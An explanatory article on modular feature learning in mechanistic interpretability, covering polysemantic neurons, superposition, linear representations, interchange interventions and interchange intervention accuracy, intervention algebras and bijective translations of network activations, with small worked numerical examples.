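# Modular feature learning: translating a neural network's activations into features that match human concepts

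## Activations, concepts and causal models

Modular feature learning is the search for new coordinates in which to describe a neural network's internal activity. The default coordinates are the network's individual artificial neurons, whose activity is usually hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for other coordinates, called features, chosen so that one feature or a small group of them represents a single concept that a person can name. The features should also be modular, which means roughly that an experimenter can set one without disturbing the others. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the algorithm its internal parts carry out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gave the subject a mathematical basis by treating feature learning as a reversible change of variables, which loses no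 information.

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output for a given input is its activation vector, h, which has n entries, one for each neuron in the layer. In the language model BERT, n is 768 for every token (a word or a piece of one). The vector h is also a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, during training, inputs with similar patterns of activity end up near one another in this space, and many directions come to correspond to properties of the input that help with prediction.

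### Polysemantic neurons

The simplest way to read an activation vector is to match each neuron to one concept, but this works only for some neurons. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces discussion of polysemantic neurons back to a 1981 work by Hinton.

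One possible cause, which is fairly harmless, is that the layer stores concepts along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two concepts with values a and b, the first neuron holding a and the second b. If the stored vector is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons hold (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but no information is lost, because rotating back recovers a and b exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of axes.

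Another possible cause is that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that every concept cannot then have its own neuron. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It can work when few of the concepts are present in any one input, because concepts with overlapping directions then rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the observation of polysemantic neurons led to the superposition hypothesis.

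Rotating the coordinates turns n numbers into n other numbers, so it can undo a tilt of the axes but cannot supply a separate perpendicular axis for each of more than n concepts. Polysemantic neurons alone do not show whether a network has tilted axes or more concepts than neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports trained networks whose neurons were polysemantic even though there were fewer properties to store than neurons. It suggests that training is likelier to settle on an overlapping code because there are many more ways to encode a computation with overlapping sets of neurons than with separate ones. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models.

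### Concepts as directions

If single neurons are poor units, directions in activation space are the usual alternative. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the distance along it gives the strength of the concept. In symbols, for an input x,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are fixed directions and ρ₁(x) is the degree to which the first property is present in x. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". How far such regularities reach depends a good deal on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of analogies of this kind on one benchmark and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

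The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept a network uses lies along a direction, and a weak version, in which some do. There are good counterexamples to the strong version. Certain language models place the days of the week around a circle, so the concept needs a two-dimensional subspace (a plane) rather than a single direction. Some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, encode the position of an item in nested shells. Many cases support the weak version, but Lee and colleagues object that it is close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". They want each claim to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset.

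One reviewed case, involving the board game Othello, shows why the exact concept matters. Researchers trained a small language model on game records, then fitted linear probes, classifiers that read a property off weighted sums of the activations. Probes trained to distinguish black from white pieces scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while those trained to distinguish the player's own pieces from the opponent's scored 99 per cent. The activations encoded the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by colour, which a human spectator would have tried first.

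*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It adds that no operation singles out the neuron axes in the residual stream (the running vector to which a transformer's layers add their results), so there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with those axes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of claims that differ in what they count as the same representation. Geiger and colleagues worry that linearity is too restrictive an assumption to build into a theory. They prefer to allow any decomposition into modular features, including curved ones, and to test which are useful by experiment.

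Even a better probe can show only that a concept is readable from the activations, not that the rest of the network uses it. To test whether the network uses the concept, one has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. The theory's tools for this come from the study of causation.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A deterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of the others. In the models relevant here, dependence runs one way, from inputs through intermediate variables to outputs, so setting the inputs determines the value of every other variable.

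A hard intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values and ignores the mechanisms that would normally determine them. All other mechanisms stay the same. Variables downstream of an altered variable are recomputed from its new value, and those upstream keep their values.

A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are the neurons, their values are real numbers, and each neuron's mechanism is the weighted sum and activation function that compute its value from the previous layer. Interpretability has an advantage over most sciences that study causes. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because a researcher can measure and set every variable of a network with perfect precision. But a human reader learns very little from a complete list of the network's mechanisms.

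A small algorithm written by a person fits the definition equally well. The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have long used to test reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has four input variables X1 to X4, one per shape, and three more:

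- Y1 is True if X1 and X2 are the same shape.
- Y2 is True if X3 and X4 are the same shape.
- Z, the output, is True if Y1 and Y2 agree.

Y1, Y2 and Z are all True when the input is four triangles. A hard intervention that sets Y1 to False changes Z to False but leaves the triangles and Y2 unchanged.

The algorithm is the high-level model, a hypothesis about how a network might solve the task, and the network is the low-level model. Correct answers on all 81 possible inputs would not confirm the hypothesis, because other procedures give the same answers. For example, a network could look up each answer in a table of 81 stored results, or it could compute whether the first pair is equal and do everything else in the last step. These procedures differ from the algorithm in their intermediate variables, so testing the hypothesis requires intervening on those variables.

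### Swapping a value between two runs

The field relies on a test called the interchange intervention. One runs a model on a source input and records the value of some intermediate variable, then runs the model on a base input with that variable fixed to the recorded value. Everything computed downstream of the variable then reflects both inputs. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) mentions that many researchers know the same operation as activation patching. He stresses that the inserted value is always one that the variable takes for some input. Methods that push an activation in a chosen direction or add noise to it don't guarantee this.

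In the equality algorithm, suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), and Y1 takes its value from the source.

| Run | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | True | False | False |
| Source alone | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y1 from the source | False | False | True |

Both inputs give False by themselves. The swap combines an unequal first pair with an unequal second pair, so the output becomes True. This is a useful test case because a network would output False if the swap had no effect or if it carried over everything about the source.

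To apply the test to a network, one first needs an alignment, an assignment of some part of the network to each concept. One then makes the same swap in both models and compares the outputs. A single agreement proves little when there are only two possible answers, so researchers repeat the comparison over many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

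IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tried)

Hierarchical equality has 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for swaps of Y1, the same number for swaps of Y2, and 81³ = 531,441 for swaps that take Y1 from one source and Y2 from another. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. An IIA of 100 per cent means the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap.

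Lower scores need a baseline. With three shapes to choose from, a third of the possible pairs are equal, so a randomly chosen base and source have the same value of Y1 five times in nine. A network that solves the task perfectly, but whose output is unaffected by the swap, would therefore score about 56 per cent on swaps of Y1.

### Which coordinates to swap in

In the algorithm, it is clear what to swap because Y1 is a named variable. A network has only neurons, and swapping their values may not work even if the network does compute whether each pair is equal. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on hierarchical equality until it made no errors. They then tried assigning Y1 and Y2 to whole neurons, but no assignment they tried scored above 0.73.

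The same paper has a network small enough to check by hand. It decides whether two statements are both true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for True and 0 for False, and there are two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂  
h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The output is True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The matching algorithm has one intermediate variable for each statement. If the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, True), taking the first variable from the source makes both variables True, so the algorithm outputs True. The obvious counterpart in the network is to copy the first neuron's value from the source. That value is 0.60 and the second neuron keeps its base value of 0.94, so the sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8. The test fails because the network outputs False.

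But 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, and the hidden layer only rotates the input by that angle. If we rotate the activation vector back by 20 degrees before the swap, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂, which are (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28 in the two neurons. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. This swap changes both neurons, even though it concerns only one statement. The right coordinates are easy to guess from this network's weights but hard to guess in a trained network, and the central problem of modular feature learning is to find coordinates in which such swaps succeed.

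The rotation is a bijection, meaning that it pairs each setting of the neurons with exactly one setting of the features, so one can always recover the exact activations from the features. The step from features to concepts usually discards detail, and in *Causal Abstraction* Geiger and colleagues call this kind of abstraction "lossy". For example, Y1 has two values, while the first pair of shapes can take nine forms, three of them equal and six unequal. A square with a triangle and a square with a pentagon may well leave different numbers in the features that carry Y1, but both count as False, so one cannot tell from that value which shapes the network received.

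## What makes a set of features modular

In the network that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, changing the truth value of one statement meant changing both neurons. Hard interventions on neurons are a poor tool for this. Rotating back gives two features,

f₁ = 0.94·h₁ + 0.34·h₂  
f₂ = −0.34·h₁ + 0.94·h₂

which equal the inputs x₁ and x₂. Suppose we want to set f₁ to 1 and leave f₂ alone. If the input is (0, 1), the neurons have to go from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). If the input is (0, 0), they have to go from (0, 0) to (0.94, 0.34). A hard intervention inserts the same constants whatever the input, so no single one does both. Fixing both neurons fixes f₂ along with f₁, and fixing only one neuron leaves f₁ dependent on the other.

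Earlier theories of causal abstraction could not handle this because they built each high-level variable from its own separate group of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues point out that this leaves out any quantity formed from overlapping groups. Here the groups overlap completely, because f₁ and f₂ both depend on both neurons.

### Edits that build on the old mechanism

A recipe that does work is to compute the neurons as usual, read off f₁, and add (1 − f₁) times the direction (0.94, 0.34). This keeps the network's own computation and adjusts the result. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of edit an interventional, defined as a function that takes a model's old mechanisms and returns new ones. Hard and soft interventions are special cases. In a hard intervention, the new mechanism is always the same constant. In a soft intervention, it can be any function of the variables but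 doesn't depend on the old mechanism.

In their example, X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is True if X is greater than 5. The last column of the table adds a variant in which Y started with a different mechanism.

| Edit to Y | Result if Y was "X > 5" | Result if Y was "X > 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: make Y True | True | True |
| Soft: make Y "X ≤ 5" | X ≤ 5 | X ≤ 5 |
| Interventional: negate Y's mechanism | X ≤ 5 | X ≤ 3 |

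The soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect on the original model, but different effects if someone has already edited Y. This difference matters when we combine edits. A soft intervention could set f₁ to 1 in the rotation network, but only by replacing the mechanisms of both neurons. A soft intervention for f₂ would then replace both mechanisms again and undo the setting of f₁.

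Any function from models to models with the same variables counts as an interventional, which is far too permissive. Geiger and colleagues give an edit that makes X equal to 6 if Y is True and 0 if Y is False, and also negates Y's mechanism. If Y is True, X is 6, which makes Y False, and if Y is False, X is 0, which makes Y True. The edited model therefore has no consistent assignment of values, and making the same edit again produces a model with two. Such an edit doesn't resemble setting a feature, so the theory needs a way to pick out the interventionals that do.

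### The two laws

Hard interventions on single variables obey two laws:

- **Commutativity.** Edits to different variables give the same result in either order.
- **Overriding.** If two edits in a row target the same variable, the result is the same as making only the later one. Geiger and colleagues call this left-annihilativity.

If x · y means "make edit x, then edit y", commutativity means that x · y = y · x when x and y edit different variables, and overriding means that x · x′ = x′ when x and x′ edit the same variable. Both equations must hold for every model with the given variables, not just for one network. Assignments in a computer program follow the same rules. The order of "p = 3" and "q = 5" doesn't matter, and a later "p = 4" replaces "p = 3".

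A collection of edits with this structure is an intervention algebra. Put simply, Geiger and colleagues prove that any set of edits obeying the two laws acts like hard interventions on some set of variables, which may be quite different from the variables the model started with.

The proof simplifies any sequence of edits by deleting every edit that a later edit to the same variable overrides, then sorting the rest into a fixed order. For example, "A to 1, B to 2, A to 3" becomes "A to 3, B to 2". The simplified list gives each variable at most one value, which is what a hard intervention does.

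The proof covers only collections in which sequences that simplify to different lists always have different effects. This condition is needed because both laws hold even if we count capping a number at 10 and capping it at 5 as edits to two different variables. The order of the caps doesn't matter, and repeating a cap changes nothing. But the cap at 5 makes the cap at 10 redundant, and setting one variable never makes setting another redundant.

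Geiger and colleagues define modular features as variables that meet two conditions. Edits to them form an intervention algebra, and they are obtained from the network's activations by a bijective translation, which is a reversible change of variables. Examples include individual neurons, perpendicular directions in activation space, and whole components such as attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

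### Digits and bits

The decimal digits of an integer are a simple example of modular features. Setting a digit means subtracting its present contribution and adding the new one. To set the tens digit of 4728 to 9, we subtract 20 and add 90, which gives 4798. Setting the units digit to 3 then gives 4793. Making these edits in the other order gives 4723 and then the same result, 4793. Setting the units digit to 3 and then to 5 has the same effect as setting it directly to 5. Each edit is equivalent to a hard intervention on a new variable, the digit in that place, which has ten possible values. It is not a hard intervention on the integer itself, because the result depends on the old number.

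Flipping a bit violates the overriding law, which requires two flips to have the same effect as one, because the second flip undoes the first. Setting the bit to 0 and setting it to 1 both obey the law. Adding a fixed amount violates it, since adding 5 twice adds 10. Steering, a common way of controlling language models by adding a vector for some concept to the activations, therefore violates it too. Two such additions commute, but they accumulate instead of overriding each other.

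A system can have more than one set of modular variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit for a version of the equality task that uses bits instead of shapes. The circuit has two intermediate bits, D₁, which is True if the first pair is equal, and D₂, which is the final answer. The output copies D₂, so setting D₁ has no effect on the output.

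Suppose we replace D₂ with a bit E that is True if D₁ and D₂ agree. This loses no information, since D₁ and E together determine D₂. E is also True exactly when the second pair is equal, so the circuit now has the same intermediate variables as the algorithm. Changing D₁ while keeping E fixed also changes D₂ and the output. Both ways of editing the circuit satisfy the two laws, but D₁ affects the output in only one of them, because what it means to set a feature depends on what else we keep fixed.

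### Two directions at 60 degrees

We need to take the same care with directions in activation space. For example, let a and b be two directions in a plane, each of length 1 and 60 degrees apart, so that their dot product is 0.5. Each direction represents a concept. We read a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the concept's direction, and we set it by adding a multiple of that direction to bring the dot product to the value we want. We start from the zero vector and set both concepts to 1.

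| Order | Final vector | Reading for a | Reading for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | a + 0.5b | 1.25 | 1 |
| b, then a | 0.5a + b | 1 | 1.25 |

Adding a raises the reading for b to 0.5, so bringing that reading to 1 takes only half a step of b. That half step raises the reading for a from 1 to 1.25. The result depends on the order of the edits, so they break the commutativity law.

The remedy is to change how we read the concepts. Any vector in the plane has the form f_a·a + f_b·b, and the inverse of the matrix with columns a and b gives the two coefficients. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87), they are

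f_a = h₁ − 0.58·h₂  
f_b = 1.15·h₂

Adding a multiple of a now changes only f_a, and adding a multiple of b changes only f_b. Setting both coefficients to 1 gives a + b whichever is set first, so f_a and f_b are modular even though a and b are not perpendicular.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate the same idea in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with features for "cat" and "happy". They distinguish a feature's representation vector, the direction along which the network stores it, from its probe vector, which is used to read it out. To read a feature exactly, its probe vector must be perpendicular to the representation vectors of all the other features, but the representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another.

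Adding a third direction in the plane makes this impossible. Let c be the direction 120 degrees from a, which equals b − a. Then b alone and a plus c give the same activation vector, and one cannot tell from the vector which combination produced it. The matrix with columns a, b and c has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse. For the same reason, n dimensions hold at most n linear features that one can read exactly and set separately.

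*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a plane has to represent three independent changes of sign. Measuring angles differently can make two tilted directions perpendicular, but not three directions in a plane, so changing one concept affects the others. Gao and colleagues think this overlap is one reason the same steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others.

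The distinction also separates tilted axes from superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines a representation as being in superposition if the matrix of dot products between its features' directions has no inverse. This matrix has an inverse for a and b but not for a, b and c, so only the three together are in superposition.

Networks can represent more than n features if some error is acceptable. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active for any input, and their strengths lie between −1 and 1. If the overlap between any two feature directions is below 0.01 and ten features are active, the error in reading any one of them is below 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, a number of neurons proportional to k²·log m is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But setting one feature then slightly changes the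 others, so the commutativity law holds only approximately.

Reading the features with a nonlinear method can remove the error and needs fewer neurons, about k·log(m/k). This guarantee also stops holding when more than k features are active. If features can be set separately, every combination must be possible, including all of them being active at once.

### Modular and similar terms

Researchers use several other words for well-behaved features, and none of them means quite the same as "modular" in this sense.

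A monosemantic feature responds to only one concept. Modular features need not be monosemantic. For example, neurons are modular because each can be set separately, yet many are polysemantic. A layer's neurons are therefore already a set of modular features, and the difficulty is finding modular features that also match concepts. Usage of the term varies. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) calls a code modular when each of its dimensions carries information about at most one factor, and by that definition a layer of polysemantic neurons is not modular.

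*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defines a code as sparse if it has many features but needs only a few to describe any one input. Suppose the concepts carried by a, b and c never occur together, so that one feature is enough for every input. This code is as sparse as possible, but it is not modular, because adding c to an input that contains only a gives exactly the vector for b. The digits of a long number are modular but not sparse, since most of them are usually in use.

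Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call a group of internal variables modular if each of its possible values can occur with every possible value of the remaining variables. They consider statistical independence, where knowing one feature's value tells you nothing about another's, too strict a requirement. Skin colour and hair colour are correlated in photographs of people, but an image generator could still let a user change one and keep the other. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) comes to a similar conclusion about when the optimal representation separates into modules. This depends on whether the variables' ranges combine freely, for example whether extreme values of one occur with extreme values of another.

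This condition still differs from the two laws. If the network never produced a certain combination of hair and skin colour, the two features could satisfy the laws but would fail the test of Besserve and colleagues, because setting that combination would put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

"Disentangled" has no single definition. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) contrasts a statistical definition, based on independent probability distributions, with one based on symmetries, which are changes such as moving or recolouring an object. Under the symmetry definition, each kind of change must affect only its own part of the representation. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) gives the example of a colour change affecting only a "colour subspace", and makes the definition relative to a chosen way of dividing up the changes. These changes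 accumulate, unlike setting a factor to a value. Moving an object one step to the right twice moves it two steps, while setting its position twice leaves it at the later position. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) compares several definitions and argues that the essential properties are modularity and explicitness, which roughly means that one can recover the factors from the representation.

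Features that look disentangled in the data can still have side effects when someone sets them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. They found that most features were informative about only one concept. They then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and measured the effect on all the concepts at the model's last layer.

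The target concept usually moved in the expected direction, but unrelated concepts moved too. On average, the change in the target was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the sum of the changes in the other concepts, depending on the model and the autoencoder. Because that sum covers several concept values, a ratio below 1 does not mean that any single side effect was as large as the intended effect. When Mueller and colleagues set two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features barely interacted even though each affected several concepts. The two laws also allow this, because they govern how edits combine and do not limit how many concepts a single edit affects later in the network.

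## Translating a network into feature coordinates without losing information

Besides the two laws, the definition of modular features requires a bijective translation. Converting an activation vector into features and back is easy, but rewriting the network's mechanisms in terms of those features is harder.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the small network that decides whether two statements are both true. It rotates its inputs by 20 degrees in the opposite direction, and its output neuron applies a stricter test:

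h₁ = 0.94·x₁ + 0.34·x₂  
h₂ = −0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂  
z = 1 if 1.28·h₁ + 0.60·h₂ = 2, and z = 0 otherwise

The weights 1.28 and 0.60 are cos 20° + sin 20° and cos 20° − sin 20°, rounded. With unrounded weights, the weighted sum of the two neurons is exactly x₁ + x₂. This equals 2 only if both inputs are 1, so the network computes AND.

### The translated mechanisms

Let v be a complete setting of the network, meaning a value for each of x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂ and z. Let F(v) be the setting we get if every mechanism recomputes its variable once from the values in v. If v comes from an actual run of the network, recomputing changes nothing, so F(v) = v and v is a solution of the model.

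The translation τ can be any bijection from settings of the neurons to settings of the features. Its inverse, τ⁻¹, turns features back into neurons. If v* is a setting of the features, the mechanisms of the translated model are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

We convert the features into neuron values, run the network's own mechanisms once, and convert the result back into features. To compute a single feature's mechanism, we keep only that feature's entry in the result.

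In the AND network, τ leaves the inputs and the output alone and rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees:

f₁ = 0.94·h₁ − 0.34·h₂  
f₂ = 0.34·h₁ + 0.94·h₂

To find the new mechanism for f₁, we replace h₁ and h₂ with their formulas in terms of the inputs. The x₂ terms cancel, and the x₁ terms add up to (0.94² + 0.34²)·x₁, which is x₁ apart from rounding. So f₁ = x₁, and the same method gives f₂ = x₂. For the output, we write the neurons in terms of the features, as h₁ = 0.94·f₁ + 0.34·f₂ and h₂ = −0.34·f₁ + 0.94·f₂, and substitute them into the old test, which becomes f₁ + f₂ = 2.

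The translated network therefore copies each input into a feature and checks whether the two features add up to 2. It computes exactly what the original network did, but now we can read the algorithm from its mechanisms.

### Setting a feature

Suppose we set f₂ to 1 in the translated model. To make the matching edit in the original network, we compute the neuron values as usual, translate them into features, overwrite f₂ with 1, and translate back. For the input (1, 0), the neuron values are (0.94, −0.34) and the features are (1, 0). Overwriting f₂ changes the features to (1, 1), which translate back to neuron values of (1.28, 0.60). The output changes from 0 to 1.

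If S stands for overwriting the chosen features, the edited network has the mechanisms

v → τ⁻¹(S(τ(F(v))))

For a rotation, this edit adds a multiple of the feature's direction, as described earlier. The general form also covers curved translations, where no fixed direction would work. Because S is an ordinary hard intervention on the features, these edits form an intervention algebra.

Geiger and colleagues prove that the two models always agree. If we make an edit of this kind to the network, find its solutions and translate them, we get exactly the solutions of the translated model with the same features set. The proof is short:

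v = τ⁻¹(S(τ(F(v))))  
τ(v) = S(τ(F(v)))  
τ(v) = S(F*(τ(v)))

The first line means that v is a solution of the edited network. Applying τ to both sides gives the second line, because τ cancels τ⁻¹. The third line follows from the definition of F*, since running the old mechanisms and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the new mechanisms. This line means that τ(v) is a solution of the translated model with the features overwritten. Every step is reversible, so the translation neither adds nor loses solutions.

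### Every bijection passes

The proof uses only the fact that τ has an inverse, not the angle of 20 degrees, the network's weights or any concept. Every bijection therefore gives a translated model that agrees exactly with the network, and this agreement is no evidence that the features mean anything. Keeping the neurons as they are also gives exact agreement, as does a map that swaps two arbitrary activation vectors and leaves the rest unchanged.

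Even if the features are meaningful, exactness doesn't tell us which algorithm to attribute to the network. For example, rotating the hidden layer of the AND network by a further 45 degrees gives the features

g₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2  
g₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The output now depends on g₂ alone, and it is 1 if √2·g₂ = 2. In these coordinates, the network counts the true statements and checks whether there are two. This description is exact, and so is the earlier one, in which the network represented the two statements separately until the last step.

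A translation can also spoil features that already match concepts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two bits, X₁ and X₂, which each represent one concept. The new bits are Y₁, which is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ, and Y₂, which equals X₂. We can recover X₁ because it is 1 exactly when Y₁ and Y₂ differ, so the translation is a bijection. But the first concept now depends on both new bits and the second still depends on Y₂, so the concepts no longer have separate bits. The edit "set X₁ to 0" becomes "copy Y₂ into Y₁", which is not a hard intervention on the new bits, even though the predictions remain exact.

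Unlike some exact descriptions, a bijection keeps every detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of computer hardware, which can be described as operations on bits of memory or as the assembly code it runs. The assembly description is exact, but it leaves out detail that the bit-level description contains. They also note that applying several exact transformations in sequence gives a result that is still exact. A researcher can therefore translate a network first and simplify it afterwards, knowing that any disagreement with the network comes from the simplification.

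### Swapping features between runs

To find out whether particular features carry particular concepts, we need a test that some bijections fail. The distributed interchange intervention is an interchange intervention carried out on features:

1. Run the network on the source input, translate the activations, and record the chosen features.
2. Run the network on the base input up to the same layer and translate the activations.
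3. Replace the chosen features with the recorded values and keep the others.
4. Translate back into neurons and run the rest of the network.

The definition allows several sources at once, as long as each supplies a different set of features. The translation must leave the inputs unchanged, so that a base or source input is the same in both models.

Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper on distributed representations calls this a soft intervention because the layer still depends partly on the base input. In the later theory, it is an interventional.

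In the next example, the AND network has base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), and we swap the second intermediate variable. The algorithm combines the base's first input with the source's second input. Both are 1, so it predicts an output of 1. The table compares two ways of making the swap in the network.

| Swap | Neurons after the swap | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.94, −0.34) | 1 | 0 |
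| Second neuron | (0.94, 0.60) | 1.56 | 0 |
| Second feature | (1.28, 0.60) | 2 | 1 |

Only the feature swap gives the predicted output. The other swap gives (0.94, 0.60), which translates to feature values of (0.68, 0.88). It should have raised the second feature from 0 to 1 and left the first at 1. Instead, it raised the second to 0.88 and lowered the first to 0.68, a combination that no input to the network produces.

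Geiger and colleagues don't give an accuracy for this example, but the network is small enough to count every case. The following tally is a separate calculation from their formulas. There are four possible inputs and so 16 pairs of base and source. The algorithm predicts 1 for the four pairs in which the base has x₁ = 1 and the source has x₂ = 1:

| Base | Source | Weighted sum after swapping the second neuron | Output |
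|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.77 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.56 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.20 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 1 |

The neuron swap gives the wrong output for three of these four pairs. In the other 12 pairs, the sum never exceeds 1.65, so the output is 0, as predicted. Swapping the neuron has an IIA of 13/16, or 81 per cent. Swapping the second feature gives the right output for all 16 pairs, because the sum is then exactly the base's x₁ plus the source's x₂.

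The neuron swap mixes up the two statements, and its IIA of 81 per cent is only one case better than that of a network that always outputs 0. The predicted output is 0 in 12 of the 16 cases, so that network would score 75 per cent, as would the AND network left unedited. The swap correctly produces a 1 only when base and source are the same input, in which case it changes nothing.

The score also depends on how the rest of the network uses the layer. Suppose the output neuron tested whether the sum was above 1.5 instead of equal to 2. The network's answers to the four inputs would not change, since their sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2. But the neuron swap would be right in 15 cases out of 16, failing only for base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), where the sum is 1.64. The swap would disturb the first feature as much as before, but the disturbance would cause fewer wrong outputs.

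### A separate translation for each layer

The definition allows τ to mix variables from anywhere in the network. For example, we could replace a hidden neuron h₁ with h₁ + z, where z is the output. This loses no information, because we can subtract z to recover h₁. But z depends on h₁, so computing the new variable's next value requires its old value. The theorem still holds, but the translated model contains a loop and no longer runs in order from inputs to outputs.

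Researchers usually rule this out by giving each layer its own translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, make the restriction explicit. Each layer has a bijection from its neurons to an equal number of features, and the translation of the whole network consists of these bijections side by side. If F_k is the old mechanism leading from layer k to the next layer, the new one is

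f → τ_{k+1}(F_k(τ_k⁻¹(f)))

When each layer has its own translation, the features of a layer depend only on the features of the layer before, just as the neurons do. A swap at one layer also takes little compute, because it uses only that layer's translation and its inverse. However, no feature can combine neurons from different layers.

Many applications translate only a single layer and leave every other variable unchanged. The rotation in the AND network is one example, as are all the feature-learning methods that Geiger and colleagues express as translations.

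### Families of translation

Even for one layer there are far too many bijections to search, so researchers choose a family of maps and look for a good one within it. The table lists four families, starting with the most restrictive.

| Family | Features | Way back to the neurons | What it can keep apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | f = h | h = f | Concepts stored on different neurons |
| Orthogonal matrices | f = Qh | h = Qᵀf | Concepts stored along perpendicular directions |
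| Invertible matrices | f = Ah | h = A⁻¹f | Concepts stored along tilted directions, if these are linearly independent |
| Invertible neural networks | A series of reversible steps | Undo the steps in reverse order | Also some concepts stored along curves |

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the activation space, keeping all lengths and angles the same. Its inverse is its transpose, Qᵀ, which swaps the matrix's rows and columns and takes almost no computation. Sutter and colleagues point out that the 2023 work uses the term "rotation" while its software uses orthogonal matrices, and that this makes no difference to what the maps can do. Flipping the sign of one feature turns a reflection into a rotation, and flipping it before a swap and back afterwards has no effect on the swap.

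Geiger and colleagues argue that rotations should be sufficient if the linear representation hypothesis is correct. But this also seems to require that the directions of different concepts be perpendicular. The previous section's example of two directions 60 degrees apart shows why. Suppose a network stores x₁ along a = (1, 0) and x₂ along b = (0.5, 0.87), and outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ = 2. If we measure along a and at right angles to it, the two features are x₁ + 0.5·x₂ and 0.87·x₂.

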